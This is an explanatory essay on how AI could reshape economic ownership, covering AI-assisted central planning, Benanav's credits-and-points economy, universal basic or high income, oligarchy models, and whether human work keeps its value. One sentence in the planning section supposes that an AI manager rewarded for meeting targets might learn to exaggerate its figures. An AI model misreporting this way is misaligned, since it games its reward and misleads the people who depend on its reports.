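Suppose there are ten cafés and α is 0.2. If headquarters can keep track of only two cafés, coordination must make the managers' efforts more than six times as valuable. If AI lets it keep track of all ten, coordination need make them only about 25% more valuable. The formula applies only if the managers' knowledge can be passed to headquarters. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect people to keep an advantage for some time in rare situations and in judging unusual tastes, but they expect these exceptions to shrink. The model shows when central ownership is efficient, whoever the owner is, so it supports larger private companies as much as socialism.

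There is also a mathematical argument for markets. Truth on the Market's *How Much Information Do Markets Require?* (2023) cites a 1974 proof that no system can reach efficient outcomes with less information than competitive markets use, and a 1982 proof that no other system can do so with as little. This argument was strong when information was hard to send and process. It matters less if AI makes that easy, because a planner could then use more information than a market needs.

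AI does not remove people's reasons to lie. Suppose the bakery tells the planner that a crate of bread takes three units of electricity when it really takes two. The computer now recommends 24 crates of bread and 48 of clothes, and sends the bakery 72 units of electricity, 24 more than it needs. The bakery can keep the extra for emergencies or for its managers' private use. Total value falls from 360 to 336, even though the computer solved its equations correctly. Electricity meters could catch this lie, but they would be less help against a hospital that exaggerates how sick its patients are. An AI manager rewarded for meeting targets might also learn to exaggerate.

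The values are the hardest numbers to supply. If the planner values a crate of bread at 11 instead of 4, the best plan is 60 crates of bread and no clothes. For ordinary goods, the planner can use sales in shops as a guide, raising the price of bread and making more of it if bread runs out while clothes pile up. But sales do not show how much bread people would give up for cleaner air, or how the planner should weigh a rich person's wishes against a poor person's. Faster computers will not resolve people's disagreements about these questions.

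### Credits, points and elected boards

The economic historian Aaron Benanav has designed an economy around that disagreement, which Morozov describes and criticises in The Ideas Letter's *Socialism After AI*. Benanav objects that capitalism pursues profit and Soviet planning pursued output, each sacrificing everything else to a single goal. He wants an economy that can pursue several goals, such as sustainability, free time and good working conditions, without converting them all into money.

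Benanav's main mechanism is a pair of digital currencies. In *Más allá del capitalismo—2* (Benanav, 2025), the Spanish version of an article in *New Left Review*, individuals spend credits on their own consumption, while firms use points to pay for supplies, labour and premises. Nobody can exchange one for the other. Everyone receives free basic services and a basic income in credits, and people who work get extra credits through associations organised by occupation. Each person also gets "free points" to give to political, cultural or religious groups.

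A bakery in this economy would still choose its suppliers and compete for customers. It would receive points according to its share of consumer spending. But it could not save those points, pay them to its owners or use them to expand, so it would gain nothing by cutting corners to make a surplus. If it wanted a new oven that used less energy, it would have to ask for the money.

*Constructing a Socialist Investment Function* (Benanav, 2025), a set of slides for a talk, describes a society that sets aside perhaps 20% of its resources each year and divides them among about twenty elected investment boards, for sectors such as health care, energy and education. If the shares were equal, each board would control 1% of the economy's resources. Workers, users and local communities would elect its members. Applicants would state their costs in money but describe benefits, such as cleaner air or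 easier shifts for nurses, without pricing them. Experts would rule out projects that cost more and achieve less than others. The board would then vote on the rest, with some power to veto projects and to force a run-off between incompatible ones. It might have to choose between building new public housing to a high standard and renovating old buildings, which is better for the environment.

Computers would have a smaller role in Benanav's system than many advocates of AI planning imagine. He originally proposed a "Data Matrix" that would track purchases and let anyone test the likely effects of a decision. In an interview with Elvander (2026), *Yes, Let's Talk About the Cookshops of the Future*, he said he now calls it a common ledger because the old name sounded like science fiction. The ledger would inform people's decisions but would not make them. He also said he keeps markets because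 Hayek was right about dispersed knowledge. His May 2026 report, *Beyond capitalism*, proposes reaching this system through a series of reforms.

One weakness is that firms have little reason to save money they can't keep. Benanav expects firms to spend their whole budget in each cycle, and public bodies with such budgets are notorious for buying things they don't need at the end of the year. He replies that firms would still face prices and a fixed budget, so waste would leave them with less for other aims such as better working conditions. This would motivate a bakery whose staff cared about those aims, but not one whose staff mostly wanted a quiet life, unless customers went elsewhere.

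Morozov's objection is about AI itself. The boards would decide what AI should do according to values that voters already hold, but people's values change as they use it. Nobody voted on whether chatbots should become companions or help with homework, and people are forming their opinions of this only as they live with it. If a board ordered AI companies to meet official targets for fairness and well-being, the resulting systems might still feel as though somebody else had designed them. Morozov would prefer many experiments, such as a city running open models trained on local documents, or artists and archivists building models for endangered languages. He says much less than Benanav about who would pay for the chips or settle disputes between the projects.

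### Socialists who doubt that automation helps

Benanav's design does not depend on full automation, and he is sceptical of those who expect it soon. In his 2020 book *Automation and the Future of Work*, he argued that good jobs were scarce mainly because economies were growing slowly, not because of machines. He reasons that employment grows at roughly the growth rate of output minus the growth rate of output per worker. If output grows by 3% a year and output per worker by 2%, the number of jobs grows by about 1%. If both grow by 1%, the number of jobs does not grow, even though output per worker is rising half as fast as before. His *Más allá del capitalismo—I* returns to this long slowdown and to the shift of work from industry to services.

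If he is right, public control of investment might have solved the problem of the past few decades, but public ownership of robots would not have. His claim is about an economy in which machines could do only some of the work, so the future could be different. Full automation would also cause problems for his own design. Extra credits for work would disappear, leaving people with only basic income and services, and the workers' seats on the investment boards would represent hardly anyone.

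Other Marxists expect automation to destroy profit. In Marx's theory, only human labour creates new value, and machines pass on the value that went into making them. Song (2026) models this in *AGI and the Limits of Value Production*. Suppose 100 workers each create 10 of value a year and receive 6 in wages. Their employers have 1,000 invested in buildings and machines and pay 600 in wages, so they make 400 on a total of 1,600, a profit rate of 25%. They then replace 90 of the workers with AI that costs 2 per worker replaced. The remaining ten workers produce a surplus of only 40 on a total investment of 1,240, so the profit rate falls to about 3%, and it reaches zero when the last worker is replaced.

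Competition would push employers to automate anyway, as Marx argued in *The Fragment on Machines*. Song notes that new kinds of human work could prevent the collapse in profit if they appeared quickly enough.

The result depends entirely on the premise that machines cannot create value. Trammell and Patel count whatever machines add to output as income for the machines' owners, and in their account a fully automated economy could pay very high returns. Even some Marxists might question the premise for this kind of AI. Villarreal describes "artificial universal machines" that could do any sort of labour. If people create value because they can do any kind of task, such machines might create it too.

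Even if Song is right, the end of profit would not give the public ownership of the machines, though it might bring down capitalism. Robots would still make bread, and whoever owned the robots would own the bread. An owner whose machines could supply everything he wanted would not need to sell anything at a profit. Frase accepts that an economy without wage labour would no longer be capitalist, but the rentism he describes is just as unequal.

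### Who would run the plan

Acemoglu's main worry about AI socialism is power. He gives the example of the famine in Ukraine in the early 1930s, which killed five million people. In his view, it happened because Stalin knew enough about the harvest to take as much grain as possible, not because his government miscalculated. He argues that better computers would have helped Stalin take even more.

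The same objection applies to Levi's proposals. Levi is willing to consider a single AI system, a democratic "caretaker" that would do most necessary work and label AI-generated media. Chapman, who supports AI socialism, asks who could challenge such a system's decisions or stop using it. A system that kept a record of everything people generated with AI would also be very effective for spying on them, which was Thiel's point about communism.

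Benanav would divide power among around twenty boards, so that no single one could direct the whole economy. People with more credits could not buy factories or influence over investment. The free points would pay for parties and campaign groups that the boards might prefer not to fund. Still, somebody would have to issue both currencies and decide how much each board receives. Benanav leaves the method open, suggesting a survey, negotiation or a political process. Whoever controlled whichever was chosen would have a great deal of influence over all the boards.

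Chapman draws on the older ideas of the Dutch communist Anton Pannekoek, who warned that replacing private bosses with state managers would not give workers control, and wanted workplaces to elect delegates whom they could recall at any time. Chapman would have data-centre technicians, model developers and electricity workers elect councils with access to budgets and safety reports. Patients, tenants and others affected by the systems would also have seats. A public fund might own important computing equipment but would have no monopoly, and journalists and independent researchers would be free to test the systems and expose abuse.

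These are reasonable safeguards, and Acemoglu's own argument suggests that private AI needs some of them too. He worries about Google and Microsoft controlling what people know, and wants regulation to keep information decentralised. But recalling a delegate works only if the councils can force the delegate to leave. Today, technicians could shut down a data centre whose managers ignored a vote. Under full automation there might be no technicians, and the councils would need another way to stop machines that obeyed people who ignored a vote.

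Having several independent providers, as Chapman suggests, would make it harder for anyone to seize control of everything. It would also mean building some things twice and giving up part of the coordination that made a single plan attractive.

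## The case for abundance under private ownership

Defenders of private ownership expect that AI could let people live very well without owning the machines. Most people who buy bread have never owned a bakery or voted on how to run one, but they get cheap bread because bakeries compete for their money. Defenders expect AI to extend this arrangement to almost everything. Their argument depends on competition turning lower costs into lower prices, a modest tax giving everyone an income, and private owners making the economy grow faster than a state could.

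### From lower costs to lower prices

Suppose a chair costs $100 to make, and robots cut this to $10. If several workshops have such robots, each can win customers by charging a little less than the others, and the price falls towards $10. If only one company has them, it can charge $99 and keep nearly all the saving. People who own no machines therefore gain much from the saving only if the owners really compete.

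The best-known version of the argument is *Moore's Law for Everything*, an essay by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2021). He wrote that people can afford a good life if they get more money or if prices fall. Labour is the main cost at many stages of production, so AI should make most things cheaper. If robots built a house on land the buyer already owned, using materials from the site and solar power, it might cost little more than the rent on the robots, and that rent would fall once robots made robots. Altman asked readers to imagine housing, food and education halving in price every two years for decades, a rate that would cut prices by 97% in the first ten years.

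He acknowledged that televisions and computers had become cheaper in the United States while housing, healthcare and higher education had become more expensive. According to Serious Insights' *Intelligence Too Cheap to Meter*, he later called AI "massively deflationary" except where policy gets in the way, citing housebuilding in San Francisco as an example. Robots cannot make housing cheaper where builders are unable to get permission to build.

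Rapidly falling prices would also hurt borrowers. If prices and incomes halve every two years, a fixed mortgage becomes twice as hard to repay in that time. Altman predicted in March 2026 that GDP might plummet in a "forever deflationary world", even as people got more goods (Fortune, 2026).

### What a high income for everyone would cost

Lower prices do not help someone with no income. In 2021, Altman proposed a yearly tax of 2.5% on the value of large companies and privately held land, with the proceeds shared among all adults. He started from $50 trillion of companies and $30 trillion of land, and assumed that both would double in a decade but lose 15% of their value because of the tax. Taxing the resulting $136 trillion at 2.5% would give each of 250 million adults roughly $13,500 a year, which was close to the US poverty line for one person in 2021. But if prices halved every two years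 over that decade, it would buy what $432,000 bought in 2021.

In an April 2026 post quoted in Reason's *Elon Musk's Mistaken Call for a 'Universal High Income'* (2026), Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, called for a "universal HIGH INCOME" paid through federal cheques. He argued that this would not cause inflation because AI and robots would increase the supply of goods far more than the money supply grew. He has put the chance of a future in which nobody needs a job at 80%, according to Fox Business' *Musk predicts AI will create 'universal high income'*. Fortune (2026) noted that when he raised the idea in 2024, he did not explain how the payments would work.

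Widerquist (2026), in *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income*, accepts that Musk could be right about inflation but calls the prediction "wishful thinking". According to Fox Business' *Elon Musk backs 'universal high income' to combat AI job losses*, Sanjeev Sanyal, a former adviser to India's finance minister, wrote that the scheme would bankrupt any government that tried it. Whether prices rise depends largely on where the money comes from and when. If the government taxes owners to pay for the cheques, total spending and prices need not rise. If it creates new money before the robots have produced the extra goods, prices will go up.

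Whether a government could afford to pay everyone an income depends mainly on how much the economy has grown. In a country of 100 people with an average income of 100, total output is 10,000. If machines raise output tenfold to 100,000 and all of it goes to one owner, a 10% tax raises 10,000, which is enough to pay everybody today's average income. The same payment would take a 50% tax if output had only doubled, and a 1% tax if it had grown a hundredfold.

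These rates are a little too low, because the government would still need money for schools, hospitals and defence, and because taxes can discourage investment. If each percentage point of tax reduced output by 1%, the 10% rate would have to be about 11.3%. Even so, Sanyal's objection fails for an economy ten times the size of today's, though it is right about the present economy, where the payment would take all of its output.

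Tenfold growth takes 116 years at 2% a year, 24 years at 10% and 9 years at 30%. Someone who loses her job in the second year needs an income long before the economy has grown enough for a small tax to provide a large one. In an interview quoted in Telecom Live's *ET@Davos 2026* (2026), Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, said he expects "radical abundance". But Lichtenberg (2026) reports that he also expects about a decade of turbulence first.

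The example also leaves people very unequal, with 90,100 for the owner and 100 for each of the others. A payment that takes a tenth of total income gives each recipient a tenth of the average, so the tax can be small only if recipients accept having far less than the owner.

### What a rich economy would still be short of

Falling behind matters most for things that machines cannot make more of. Semafor's *Elon Musk wants to give everyone "universal high income"* joked that everyone could live in a penthouse in Musk's future, but a building has only one top floor.

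Suppose the country in the example has 100 equal plots of land, and before automation each person spends a fifth of their income, 20, on renting one. If everyone still spends a fifth of their income on land after automation, the owner spends 18,020 and the other 99 people spend 1,980 between them, so the rent on a plot rises from 20 to 200. That is twice the whole basic payment, and each of the 99 can rent only a tenth of a plot. The owner might not want that much land, but even if he spent only 2% of his income on it, the rent would be about 38, nearly double what it was. The other 99 could buy as much food and furniture as before, but they would have less room to live in.

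A tax on land could fix much of this. If the state collected all the rent and divided it equally, each person's share would equal the rent on an average plot, however high rents went. Altman's plan, which takes the idea of taxing land from the 19th-century economist Henry George, goes in this direction, but its 2.5% tax would probably collect only part of the rent.

Status is harder to share out, because only a tenth of people can be in the top tenth of anything. Human attention is also limited by the hours in a day, so an hour with a human teacher or nurse could become more expensive even as machine-made goods became almost free. This would hurt people living on a fixed payment but benefit anyone whose time others wanted to buy.

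### Whether faster growth makes up for a smaller share

Advocates of private ownership can accept this inequality and still argue that a small share of a fast-growing economy is worth more than an equal share of a slow-growing one. Altman wrote that dividing wealth more fairly raises living standards once, while growth raises them continually. He therefore wanted the tax on companies to be much smaller than their average growth rate. OpenAI's *The Participation Economy* (2026) adds that people need to be free to start companies and apply AI to problems that governments might not anticipate. Hayek made a similar argument about knowledge that nobody has until someone tries something.

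Suppose an economy under private ownership grows by 10% a year, while one under public ownership grows by 7% and shares its output equally. After 25 years, the private economy is 10.8 times its original size and the public one 5.4 times. In the private economy, a person without capital whose only income is an equal share of a 10% tax on output receives slightly more than today's average income. In the public economy, she receives five times as much. If both growth rates continued, private ownership would make her better off only after 83 years. With a 50% tax, she would break even after 25 years, provided the higher tax did not slow growth. The argument from growth therefore supports private ownership with a substantial tax much better than private ownership with a small one.

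### From cheques to access

Altman has since changed his mind about how people should share in the gains. On 30 April 2026, according to Asia Business Daily, he said in an interview that cash alone would not be enough. Weeks, in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net*, quotes him as preferring "collective ownership that could be in compute or in equities or something else". (OpenAI had already proposed a public wealth fund that month.)

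In June, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, set out a plan in *Built for broad benefit* (2026) to give everyone on Earth a "personal AGI". They wrote that automating everything would be unfulfilling and dangerous, and that people should keep deciding what is worth doing. *The Participation Economy* describes what this might look like. A nurse or a mechanic could use AI agents to turn her expertise into a product without first hiring a technical team. She would set the goals, judge the results and take responsibility for them.

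This abundance differs from the kind in the 2021 essay because people would still earn money by working with AI. This arrangement would not last under full automation, when machines could also choose the projects and check the results. The nurse's agent would be useful to her at home, but it would compete with everyone else's for customers.

OpenAI also concedes that markets alone may not spread the gains. In June 2026, the 10% of its business customers that used AI most generated 8.3 times as much AI output per active user as firms in the middle, up from 2.6 times in January. The amount of text a model writes is a poor measure of profit, but the widening gap suggests that selling everyone the same tools does not make everyone equally able to use them.

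### Whether owners would choose to share

In his mostly hopeful 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected AI to bring large advances in biology, neuroscience and economic development, according to madplay's *Dario Amodei's 《The Adolescence of Technology》*. He gives owners two reasons to share. The first is duty. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, from January 2026, he recalls that industrialists such as Rockefeller and Carnegie felt they owed society something, and argues that those who gain most from AI should give away "both their wealth and their power", in a passage quoted by the blog cyanbane. The Mainstream (2026) reports that Anthropic's co-founders have pledged 80% of their wealth. The second reason is self-interest. Amodei supports progressive taxes on AI profits and warns billionaires who resist them that they may get "a bad version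 designed by a mob". That warning works only as long as the public can frighten or outvote them.

Saint-Paul (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy*, considers owners who control policy and care only about profit. In his model, people buy one unit of each good in a fixed order, starting with necessities and moving on to luxuries until their money runs out. AI replaces all skilled workers, so the middle class disappears and everyone earns the same unskilled wage. One owner controls the best method of making each good. He charges what the good would cost to make by the old method, so none of the saving reaches customers as a lower price. A tax on profits pays for a basic income. The number of goods each person can then buy is:

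goods = w / [p(1 − t) + ct]

Here w is the wage, p is the price of a good, c is what it costs to make and t is the tax rate. Suppose the wage is 60, and each good sells for 10 and costs 2 to make:

| Tax on profits | Basic income | Goods each person buys | Owner's profit per good sold, after tax | All owners' profit per customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 6 | 8 | 48 |
| 50% | 40 | 10 | 4 | 40 |
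| 75% | 90 | 15 | 2 | 30 |

An owner who makes bread, one of the first six goods, wants no tax, because everyone buys his product anyway. The owner who makes the tenth good sells nothing without a basic income, so he wants a tax of 50%. A higher rate would cost him money without bringing him any more customers. A single owner who decides policy therefore sets the basic income just high enough for people to buy what he sells.

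Saint-Paul gets a harsher result, with no redistribution at all, when owners compete to influence the government with money. Abolishing the 50% tax would be worth 4 per customer to each of the six makers of necessities, or 24 in all. It would cost the four makers of luxuries 4 each, or 16 in all, so the makers of necessities can outbid them. An investor with shares in every company would also want the tax abolished, since total profit is highest without it.

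This undermines the popular argument that owners will have to share or run out of customers. Some owners would lose their customers, but owners as a group would lose money by paying people to buy their goods, because they would get the money back only by making more goods, which has its own costs. If the goods cost nothing to make, like the tea in Frase's rentism, the formula gives owners the same total profit at any tax rate below 100%, so they would have no financial reason to support or oppose the tax.

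Owners could also keep their customers by blocking AI, so that companies would still need skilled workers. Makers of luxuries prefer this when they expect too little redistribution for people to afford their products. If public pressure makes high taxes likely, makers of necessities try to block AI to avoid the taxes, while makers of luxuries are more willing to accept it. Saint-Paul also finds that AI could be blocked even without high taxes if owners value staying in business for its own sake, because makers of luxuries would then pay more to survive.

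In the model, owners hold all the political power, and Saint-Paul notes that a worker with the deciding vote would choose a positive tax. All production in the model still requires unskilled labour, so only skilled work has been automated.

### A payment that someone else can stop

Weeks objects that income schemes run by technology companies could replace democratic citizenship with dependence on a corporation, and wants public legislation and progressive taxes instead. Even a tax can fail if owners avoid it. Saint-Paul points out that owners who need skilled workers have to pay them or production stops, whereas an owner who avoids a profit tax can keep producing. A wage is therefore safer than a basic income as long as the work is necessary.

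Competition provides some protection. A baker who doubled his prices would lose his customers to other bakers, so people do not depend on any one baker's goodwill for cheap bread. But competition protects only people who have money to spend, and if the government stopped paying the basic income, no competitor would pay it instead.

The remaining protection for the payments is the law. Altman suggested a constitutional amendment setting the range within which the tax could vary, mainly to stop people from voting themselves ever larger payments. The same amendment could set a minimum. Owners would have some reason to respect it, because their shares are also legal rights, and a government that could ignore the constitution to cancel a payment might do the same to take over a company. But they might still prefer courts that protected shares and let the payments lapse.

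People could also use the good years to become less dependent on the payment. If robots became as cheap as Altman hopes, a household could buy a house, solar panels and a robot to maintain them, and would then need much less income. It would own some of the machines itself, though it would still have to find land for them.

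## The case that human work keeps its value

Owning a robot would make a household less dependent on government payments, and so would earning a good wage. Some economists think most people will continue to earn a good wage even if machines become better than people at every task. They expect that machine time will stay scarce, that some steps in production will need a person, or that customers will prefer to deal with a person. Others think firms will change so slowly that most jobs are safe for decades.

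### Why a slow cook could still find work

Suppose a machine makes 20 meals an hour and a person makes one. The machine can also design drugs, and drug companies will pay $200 for an hour of its time, so each meal uses up $10 worth of machine time. Hiring a person to make one meal saves a restaurant three minutes of machine time, so the restaurant will pay up to $10 for the person's hour of work.

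Suppose a machine is better than people at both drug design and cooking. Its time is worth more in drug design, so it makes sense to leave some of the cooking to people. Economists call this comparative advantage. How much they earn for it depends on the price of machine time. If the machine cooks 20 meals an hour and a person cooks one, the person can earn at most $10 an hour when machine time costs $200 an hour, and at most $1 when it costs $20. So comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a living wage, and it guarantees a job only where the legal minimum wage is no higher than what the person can earn.

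In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics blogger Noah Smith (2024) argues that the price of machine time could stay high. In his example, an hour's appointment is worth $1,000 with an AI doctor and $200 with a human one, but the same computing power could do $2,000 worth of electrical engineering. If the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient, society gets $2,200. Smith thinks the price would stay high even if AI became more plentiful, because a richer society would find more valuable uses for it and bid up its price. The rising rents for old Nvidia chips fit his argument for now.

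When Smith republished the essay on Noahpinion two years later, he stressed that he had called this outcome possible, not certain. It requires a limit on AI that does not also apply to people, such as a shortage of chips. A shortage of energy would not help, because people need energy too, and the owners of AI might bid up its price until others could not afford fuel or food. Similarly, horses lost out to motor vehicles partly because the land under city stables became more valuable for other things. Smith therefore favours some legal limit on the land and energy that data centres can use.

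*On comparative advantage and AGI* adds that people still keep horses for entertainment, but far fewer than they did before cars. Matthew Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, argues that a technology able to replace people in every task, including new ones, could leave them earning too little to live on. The theory of comparative advantage does not rule this out.

### Steps that still need a person

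Workers are in a stronger position if there is something machines cannot do at all. Suppose the workshops in a town sell chairs for $100 each. Machines do everything except the final safety inspection. The machine work costs $80 a chair, and human inspectors earn the other $20. Better machines then cut the cost of the machine work to $8. Every workshop would like to sell more chairs, but each chair needs an inspection, so the workshops compete for the few inspectors in town. If chairs still sell for $100, inspectors' pay can rise to $92 a chair.

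Inspectors' pay would fall gradually if more people trained for the job, but it would drop from $92 to $5 almost at once if a machine could inspect a chair for $5.

Economists call such steps bottlenecks or weak links. The Stanford economist Charles Jones, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), points out that an ordinary desktop computer is about 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones argues that growth will speed up only once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

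In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to machine learning researchers, Arvind Narayanan (2026) estimated that writing and debugging code is perhaps a third of a software engineer's work. The rest includes finding out what customers need, testing the program and answering for it if it fails. If AI made coding instant and changed nothing else, an engineer could finish only one and a half times as many projects in the same time.

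A bottleneck raises pay for people who can do the remaining work, but those who have just lost their jobs may not be among them. *Why I'm worried about job loss* makes this objection to hopeful forecasts, which tend to assume that most workers have hard-to-replace knowledge that AI needs. A dismissed chair-maker can probably learn to inspect chairs, but it is less clear that a dismissed call-centre worker can learn to decide what software a bank should build.

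The remaining work may not last either. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect that the scarce human contribution will be checking what AI has done and taking responsibility for it. But they describe how this work could disappear. Experts learn to spot mistakes by doing junior jobs, so a firm that automates those jobs trains fewer future experts. Today's experts also help create the data that trains their replacements. And when a proper check is expensive, a firm can make more money by skipping it and leaving others to bear the risk. Laws that make firms pay for their systems' mistakes would therefore do a lot to preserve this work.

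### Customers who want a person

Starbucks spent years automating its cafés, then decided this had been a mistake and began hiring more baristas per store. The economist Alex Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, gives this as an example of what he calls the relational sector, where customers pay partly for a person's involvement. He also places nursing, teaching, childcare, therapy, hospitality and live performance in this sector.

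Imas expects spending to move towards this sector as machines make other things cheap. In 1900, about 40% of American workers were in farming, and today fewer than 2% are. Food became cheap, people could eat only so much of it, and they spent the rest of their money elsewhere. Imas cites research that attributes over three-quarters of such shifts to rising incomes and the rest to changing prices. The richest fifth of American households spend about 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, but the gap is much larger for things like eating out, entertainment and education.

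In one experiment he cites, people would pay about twice as much for a product after learning that a random group of others could not have it. The participants were anonymous, so they were not trying to impress anyone. In another, people bid for art prints. Being the only copy, instead of one of many, added 44% to the value of a print by a human artist but only 21% to one that involved AI. Imas concludes that buyers see AI's work as something that anyone could reproduce.

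The experiments show that people value exclusive things and that AI weakens this effect in art, but not that patients would pay extra for a human nurse. Many people go to a doctor mainly to get well, and might choose a machine that was better at curing them.

In a comment on Imas's essay, Philip Trammell repeated the point of his Mongolian economist example. He argued that technology keeps bringing new things to buy, so what rich people spend on human service today is a poor guide to what everyone will spend on it later.

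In the earlier example of a country with one owner and 99 other people, machines produce 100,000, and all of it goes to the owner. If he spends 10% of this on services from the others, each of them earns about 101, slightly more than the average income before automation. Wages then make up about 9% of all income. Suppose the machines' output grows another tenfold. If the owner still spends 10% on people, their pay also rises tenfold, but if he spends all the extra on new machine-made goods, their pay does not change and their share of income falls to about 1%. Imas accepts that labour's share may shrink, though he does not expect it to reach zero. He limits his forecast to rich countries, because poorer ones have relied on exporting goods that machines could soon make instead.

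### Decades of adoption

Even if machines could do nearly everything, firms might take a long time to use them. In April 2025, Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published an essay with the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI with electricity and the internet. It distinguishes between inventing new methods, developing useful products, and adopting those products. Because each stage has its own delays, Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to take decades to transform the economy. They also expected more and more human work to consist of controlling AI systems, but did not try to predict what would come after that.

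Narayanan said in July 2026 that the accuracy of leading models had risen sharply over about two years, while their reliability had improved by only five or ten percentage points. If a system always succeeds at the same 70% of tasks, an employer can automate those tasks, but if it fails unpredictably 30% of the time at every task, somebody needs to watch it. He added that his framework holds unless something breaks the historical pattern, such as AI that improves itself.

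By November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expected AI capabilities to keep improving quickly (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026). They were starting a research organisation that would, among other things, measure AI's progress towards self-improvement. In their own first test of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers had rejected the papers that AI agents wrote. But their case for a slow transition now rests mostly on how slowly people and organisations change, and much less on weaknesses in the technology.

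Some of those delays will be hard to shorten. Narayanan's example is testing new medicines, which can take 10 to 15 years and thousands of patients. Other delays might shrink as AI improves. A capable system could help connect itself to a firm's records, and a new company could start without the old procedures that slow its rivals. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that a gradual start does not show that AI will keep behaving like earlier inventions. Narayanan himself expects AI to transform the economy within a couple of decades. Slow adoption would give people time to prepare for a post-labour order, but it is not a reason to think one will never arrive.

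### How people could be paid and still hardly matter

In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) examines the long run, assuming that AI can do any task given enough compute and that the supply of compute keeps growing. He calls a task a bottleneck if the economy can grow without limit only when the amount of that task done, or its price, also rises without limit. Energy and logistics are probably bottlenecks. Other work, perhaps including theatre and crafts, is "supplementary", meaning that people value it but the economy can grow without more of it.

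Restrepo shows that machines eventually take part in all bottleneck work. At first sight, comparative advantage suggests that they should leave some of it to people. But the number of people is limited, so any bottleneck left entirely to them would hold back the rest of the economy. Once machines can supply every bottleneck, people no longer multiply what machines produce. They only add to it. Leaving supplementary work aside, output is:

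Y = A(Q + C)

Q is the amount of compute, C is the compute it would take to do the work that people do, and A is the value of what one unit of compute produces. Suppose there are 100 workers, each doing work that would take 10 units of compute, so C is 1,000. If A is $2, each worker earns $20, however large Q is.

| Units of compute | Total output | Total wages | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $4,000 | $2,000 | 50% |
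| 9,000 | $20,000 | $2,000 | 10% |
| 99,000 | $200,000 | $2,000 | 1% |

Actors might keep their jobs without having to compete with machines, but their pay would have a limit too. If actors cost more than the compute that could replace them, theatres would switch to machines.

This model contradicts Smith's claim that the value of AI's time would rise without limit, because the value of a unit of compute settles at A. However, Restrepo also considers an economy in which AI does scientific research, so that each unit of compute becomes more productive. His equations then imply that wages keep rising, but labour's share still tends towards zero because the amount of compute is also growing.

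Restrepo also proves that total wages would be at least as high as before AI. If they fell below that level, a group of workers could set up a zone without AI, produce what they used to, and earn more than the market was paying them. Wages in a competitive economy therefore cannot stay that low. The proof covers workers as a group, so some could still lose badly. It also assumes that only compute and human skill are scarce. If the zone had to outbid data centres for land and electricity, its members might not be able to live as they did before, which is the danger Smith sees in a shortage of energy.

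Restrepo and Imas disagree mainly about whether enough compute can replace the human touch. If rich people always spent a fixed share of their income on human company, its price would rise without limit as they got richer, so it would be a bottleneck by Restrepo's definition. His result would then hold only if machines could supply that company. Restrepo thinks they could, and asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist when an AI could match the best in the world, knew the patient perfectly and was available at any hour. Some people would, and Restrepo's conclusion depends on how many and how much they would pay.

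It could also take a long time to come true. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second, and that all the world's computers can perform about 10^21. Ten billion brains would perform 10^26 to 10^28, so compute would have to grow between 100,000-fold and 10-million-fold to match them. It grew a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007, and at that pace matching them would take roughly 45 to 63 years. It could take much less time, because compute may grow faster and a machine may need far less of it than a brain to do a job. On the podcast Justified Posteriors, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin discussed the paper and concluded that labour's share was likely to fall a lot, but that some human work would probably keep it above zero for centuries.

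How wages change during the transition depends on what limits automation. If compute is scarce, firms start with the tasks that are cheapest to automate, and wages change gradually. If compute is plentiful and firms are waiting for better software, wages can jump up or down with each breakthrough. Workers whose last task becomes automatable, like the chair inspectors, suffer a sudden drop in pay.

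### Higher wages from a smaller share

In Restrepo's table, wages hold steady as labour's share falls. In *Resolving the automation paradox* (January 2026), the economists David Autor and B. N. Kausik estimated that a lower labour share would raise average wages in all twelve industrial countries they studied. For the United States, they found that cutting the share by one per cent of its value, say from 60% to 59.4%, would raise wages by about 2.4%. They attributed about 16% of the growth in American wages between 1954 and 2019 to the falling share.

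These figures are less secure than the general proof behind them. The formula uses the logarithm of capital per hour worked, so the results depend on the unit used to measure capital. Counting it in thousands of dollars instead of single dollars could turn the gain in wages into a loss. The paper also assumes that firms compete. If the share fell because a few companies gained the power to raise prices or hold down pay, wages would fall with it.

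Even if the estimates are right, they describe economies in which workers still received more than half of all income. Once labour's share fell below the level that maximises wages, further automation would reduce wages. The finding is therefore a reason for optimism about the next stage of automation, but not about a society that no longer needs human labour.

### Choosing which machines to build

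In their 2023 book *Power and Progress*, Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that people with power choose the direction of technology, which all these forecasts treat as given. For example, better mills and ploughs in medieval Europe mostly enriched landowners and the Church, while the peasants who used them gained little. Acemoglu and Johnson think technology raises wages when it makes workers more useful and workers have enough power to claim part of the gain.

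Johnson applies this to AI in the INET interview *Who Controls the Future of Work?*, where he calls for "pro-worker AI" and for public investment and regulation to encourage it. A company could build a system that helps nurses diagnose more illnesses themselves, or one that lets a hospital employ fewer nurses. In his view, the technology does not force the company to build the second.

Competition might force employers to replace people with AI. Suppose one clinic treats a patient for $60 with a nurse and an AI assistant, and another does it equally well for $40 with AI alone. The first clinic will lose patients, even if its managers would rather employ nurses. In *Life after work* (2025), Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil call the automation of all human labour "inevitable". They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so they have an interest in people believing this.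 They also expect most people to be better off, because wages are only one source of income.

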